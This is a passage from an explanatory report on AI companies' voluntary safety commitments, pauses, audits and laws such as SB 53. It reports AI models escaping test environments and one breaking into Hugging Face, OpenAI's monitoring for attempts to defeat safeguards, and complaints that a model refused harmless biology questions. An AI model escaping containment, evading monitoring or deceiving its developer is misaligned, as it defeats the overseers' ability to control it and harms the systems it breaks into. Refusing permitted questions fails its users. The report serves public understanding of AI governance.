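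Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. Its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Governments had also been slow to act. Some of the strongest safeguards may be more than any single company can achieve. The research organisation RAND has described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

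Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year, so Hegseth's ultimatum on the same day cannot have caused it. Williams and Freund report that Karnofsky acknowledges that the biggest change in the new version is the retreat from implied commitments to pause.

Critics complain that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was firm. It had called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this to mean that the company would stop if it had to. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to correct that impression, but point out that the exception had made every commitment conditional in principle.

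The old exception is only a partial defence. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards after another developer had created a serious danger, or was about to. When Anthropic removed the commitment, it said that the situation it feared had not arisen, so it relied instead on its general right to amend the policy, which it had always called a living document. Anthropic therefore broke no rule about how the policy could change, but anyone who had trusted the commitment to last until the exception applied had reason to feel misled.

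Williams and Freund reacted negatively to the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They argue that a commitment Anthropic would not keep could do harm. If crossing a threshold triggered a pause, Anthropic would have a reason not to admit crossing it. If it relied on its exception instead, it would have a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it was not. They prefer an open change, accompanied by a public list of safety goals and the new risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months.

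Williams and Freund still have two serious worries. A report calling the risk unacceptable would not alarm governments and the public the way a pause would, especially if Anthropic released the model anyway. Other companies may also copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Williams and Freund add that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation than it does.

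### What Anthropic did in practice

The rewrite weakened what Anthropic promised for the future, but Williams and Freund found that it did not lower any safeguard already in use. The main one is the ASL-3 standard, which Anthropic activated in May 2025. To meet it, the company built filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic adopted these measures as a precaution, before it knew they were required, and described the cost as reasonable. They were still in force in July 2026.

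The ASL-3 safeguards were fairly easy to keep. Few paying customers want help with biological weapons, although some have complained about refusals of harmless biology questions. Some competitors adopted similar filters, so Anthropic was not the only company to bear the expense. The survival of the ASL-3 safeguards is therefore weak evidence that the more expensive safeguards Anthropic moved into its recommendations for the industry would also survive competition.

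In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. They could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. This limit cost Anthropic more than ASL-3 did, since it could not sell its best model to most of its customers. But Anthropic also seems to have had some time before rivals were likely to catch up. The research group Epoch AI judged the model to be about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws.

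The restriction lasted about two months in its original form. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic now limited what most people could do with the model rather than who could use it. Far more people gained access, but whether the risk rose depends on how well the new safeguards work.

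### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever really pause. Less than six months after Anthropic rewrote its framework, OpenAI did pause, at least in part. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools connected to the internet, then restored these activities one at a time.

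On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

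OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other Astra projects were waiting for more secure systems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

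OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also introduced automatic monitoring for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical boundary and staff cannot rule it out within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. That is less than 20% of OpenAI's total computing power. For example, if the monitored activity took up half of the company's computing, monitoring would add about 10% to the total.

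Competitors did not join the pause. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI were both slowing some releases or offering models to selected partners first, but neither was stopping. The leading companies had also signed a joint letter about "pacing" AI development.

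On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra within the next ten days. The pause doesn't seem to have driven customers away. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on September 11 that demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The company may still have lost some business by not releasing the model earlier.

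OpenAI paused training again in late September, after another model escaped a restricted environment on September 20, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). On September 28, Reuters reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had not met the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended.

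The table shows how long these restraints lasted at the two companies:

| Restraint | Start | End or last known state |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | May 2025 | In force in July 2026 |
| Anthropic's limit on Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Similar model released with other safeguards on June 9 |
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | Summer 2026 | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI's slowdown of Astra | August 7, 2026 | Model released by September 11 |
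| OpenAI's second training pause | Late September 2026 | Training resuming by October 23 |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra released in November |

Apart from ASL-3, each restraint ended within about two months in a release or renewed training. OpenAI and Anthropic presented most of them as time to build better safeguards, and both companies added some, so ending them does not make them failures. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, for instance, describes stronger barriers around OpenAI's training systems as the company prepared to resume training. But the restraints show only that a leading company can withstand a pause of a few weeks. Anthropic's argument was about much longer pauses, such as the time it might take to secure model weights against the most capable states, and no company has yet tried one.

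The pauses are some evidence that a written commitment to stop can affect what a company does. OpenAI's framework required it to slow down at the Critical level, and it did so while its main competitor carried on. The break-in gave OpenAI another strong reason to act, so the framework may not have been decisive. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its own post it listed the incident first among the developments that led to them.

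By autumn OpenAI was making much the same case as Anthropic had in February. Sam Altman told staff in September that a voluntary pause might be coordinated with rival companies. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards. The post argued that a company which holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. Anthropic had reached that conclusion and withdrawn its commitment before any such pause, whereas OpenAI reached it after pausing and asked others to accept the same limits.

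### Whether anyone has used a competitor clause

No developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause to lower its safeguards. Anthropic never announced any use of its 2024 exception before replacing it. OpenAI would have to acknowledge such a step publicly, and it does not seem to have done so as of early December 2026. It tightened its safeguards during the months when it had the most reason to complain about less cautious rivals.

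OpenAI's clause may not survive in its present form. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company said in August it would revise its framework to cover training as well as release. It has apparently not published the new version yet. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal requirements, leaves the existing safety framework in use.

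The silence is less informative about Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, because they compare a model with others when judging how dangerous it is. If Meta decided that a model was not critical because a competitor's could do the same damage, the model would not reach the threshold. Meta would not have to lower any safeguard or announce an exception, and outsiders might not learn that a competitor was the reason.

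## Audits of voluntary AI commitments and the laws behind them

Outsiders seldom learn why an AI company loosened a safeguard, but they can check whether it kept its promises. An audit compares a company's commitments with public evidence of its conduct up to a certain date, so it cannot establish why a promise lapsed. A company that dropped its safety tests because a rival was gaining on it gets the same score as one that never began them. A company that runs the tests in secret may also get that score.

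### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting their weights from theft and labeling AI-generated pictures and sound. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies, counting only what the companies themselves had published by December 31, 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

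The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores it reports. The next weakest commitment, at 34%, was to reward outsiders who find and report flaws. Some companies may have scored low on security because they withheld details that would help thieves. Secrecy is a poor excuse for low scores on rewards, which work only if people know about them.

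All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The economic models would predict this difference, since customers gain more from reports on what a model can do than from information shared with the government.

High scores can also mislead. The average for labelling was 92%, partly because companies that make no pictures or sound received full marks. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before the companies signed, so, unlike King and Lenox in their study of the chemical industry, they could not tell whether the commitments changed anything.

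### The 2024 Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, they also agreed to name the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if their safeguards could not keep its risk below that level. The details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

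Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's undated list of the other companies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that six had published nothing, including Mistral, the leading French developer, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

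Counting documents is a generous test, because a company passes whatever its document contains. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard was demanding for such a young industry, but a company that copied its peers' best provisions would have scored 54%.

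In most of the frameworks, the company "may consider" pausing or will do so "as appropriate". The Seoul signatories had agreed, without such qualifications, not to go ahead. A company could therefore publish its framework on time but omit the most demanding promise.

These scores measure only what companies wrote. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious frameworks because they are under less pressure to carry them out. They also compared successive versions of the frameworks and found that between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework and removed a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards, without a clear justification. These changes loosened the framework, but the texts contain no evidence that a rival caused them.

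### The Summer 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than promises. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that range from safety tests to the treatment of whistleblowers. They could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and not every reviewer graded every area. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 points:

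| Company | Grade | Score | Previous grade (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded |

Small changes in grade mean little, since OpenAI missed another C+ by 0.02 points. xAI's grade may have fallen partly because, for the first time since the index began, the company did not answer the institute's survey.

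The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on competitors' actions. That finding concerns written commitments, and the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026. The index therefore could not include the best evidence that a company might still stop, which is that OpenAI paused some of its training in the following months.

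Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The indicators reflect this too. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another records whether the company's staff or leaders endorsed a statement the institute had promoted that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could lose marks on both without breaking any of its promises.

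Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight developers. It told Axios that its business customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can add whatever safety controls they need. It also said it was risky for "a handful of companies" to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. The objection is partly fair, because a test of a model's built-in refusals misses the controls customers add. But it does not explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul. Z.ai, which also releases open weights, scored higher than Mistral.

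### How promises became duties

California was the first American state to make safety frameworks a legal duty. Its governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with it.

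New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. In the EU, the AI Act sets the obligations, and developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they meet them.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Framework | Publish it and comply with it | Publish it and comply with it | Give regulators one that meets the code's criteria, and follow it |
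| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but leaves the strength of the commitments to the company. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, such as cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum strength for any safeguard. The company can also rewrite its framework, though it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days if the change is material. In February 2026, after the law had taken effect, Anthropic could therefore give up its commitment to pause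 as long as it explained why. xAI made its unexplained changes before SB 53 applied and would now have to justify any material ones.

The law therefore works mainly against companies that quietly loosen their safety practices. A company that ignores its own framework risks a penalty enforced by California's attorney general, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Vague frameworks also make violations harder to prove, so a company that fears being caught may respond by promising less.

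The penalties are also small. California's highest fine is $1 million per violation, about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with just over $500 million in revenue. In the invented example from the economic models, the platform gained $14 million a year by loosening its rules after a lax rival arrived. California would have to prove more than 14 violations a year, each with the highest fine, to make that unprofitable. The platform earned $864 million a year under lax rules, so a European fine of 3% of turnover would be about $26 million, enough to remove the gain if the platform was certain to pay it.

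SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model that powers chatbots. Under this exception, a developer can cite a textbook that contains the same dangerous instructions, but not a rival's chatbot. The exception does not forbid competitor clauses in the company's own framework.

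The reporting rules fill a gap left by voluntary promises. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of incidents. But California's definition of a critical incident is narrow. If an AI system broke into another company's computers and injured nobody, the break-in would qualify only if the damage was catastrophic, or if the system had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

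The EU code goes further than SB 53 because a signatory that rewrites its framework still has to meet the code's criteria. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the code, and xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act in some other way. Signatories submit their frameworks to regulators, so Mistral may have one that the public has not seen.

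### Why rivals cannot simply agree

In the same invented example, the platform did best when both companies were strict, so an agreement between them would have protected the rule. Such agreements are risky under American antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. A promise by rivals to release weaker products or delay releases can look much like a cartel's promise to produce less.

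On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind these services. They claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on September 12, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis each agreed. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

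The plaintiffs must show that the executives made an agreement and did not just express the same opinion. They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Proving an agreement may be difficult if public statements are their main evidence, but even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers wary of the next joint statement.

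Amodei had foreseen the problem and suggested in the essay that the government could mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. A waiver would remove the legal risk but would not force companies to agree, so a company that expected to gain from a race could still stay out. The waiver would also need limits, because executives allowed to discuss release dates could easily go on to discuss prices.

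Companies can already cooperate on narrower matters. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum said in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but did not say which companies had shared what. Sharing this information helps each company protect its own models, but does not stop any of them from dropping a safeguard.

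Antitrust law also weakens the pledges companies have made since retreating from unilateral pauses. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI now support the option of a pause only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under verifiable terms. Private companies could hardly arrange such a pause among themselves, even if the law allowed it. Without governments to organise it, the condition may never be met, and the pledges would then place no constraint on the companies.

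### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

A law that binds every developer avoids the antitrust problem, but critics suspect that the largest companies want such laws for their own benefit. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argues that some of them exaggerate extreme risks to win regulations that would entrench their market power and lock out smaller competitors. Audits and safety staff cost a small company a larger share of its income. Open-weight developers also cannot monitor or recall downloaded copies, so a rule requiring them to do so would effectively ban open weights and remove some of the cheapest competitors to the closed services.

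SB 53 does not fit this description well. Its heaviest duties apply only above the revenue threshold, and it does not require developers to recall models. The large companies have not acted as if such laws benefit them, either. OpenAI opposed SB 53, and the index's reviewers described Google DeepMind as "largely uncooperative on policy". Anthropic has been more supportive, which could reflect conviction, commercial interest or both. Mensch's suspicion may still prove right about future laws, because the California legislature expressly left open regulating smaller developers later, and state officials must review the definitions every year.

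Exempting small companies can reduce safety, however. A developer below the revenue threshold can release a capable open-weight model without publishing a framework, and large companies can then cite that release as a reason to weaken their own frameworks. An exemption meant to protect small competitors therefore leaves in place some of the pressure that makes voluntary commitments fragile.
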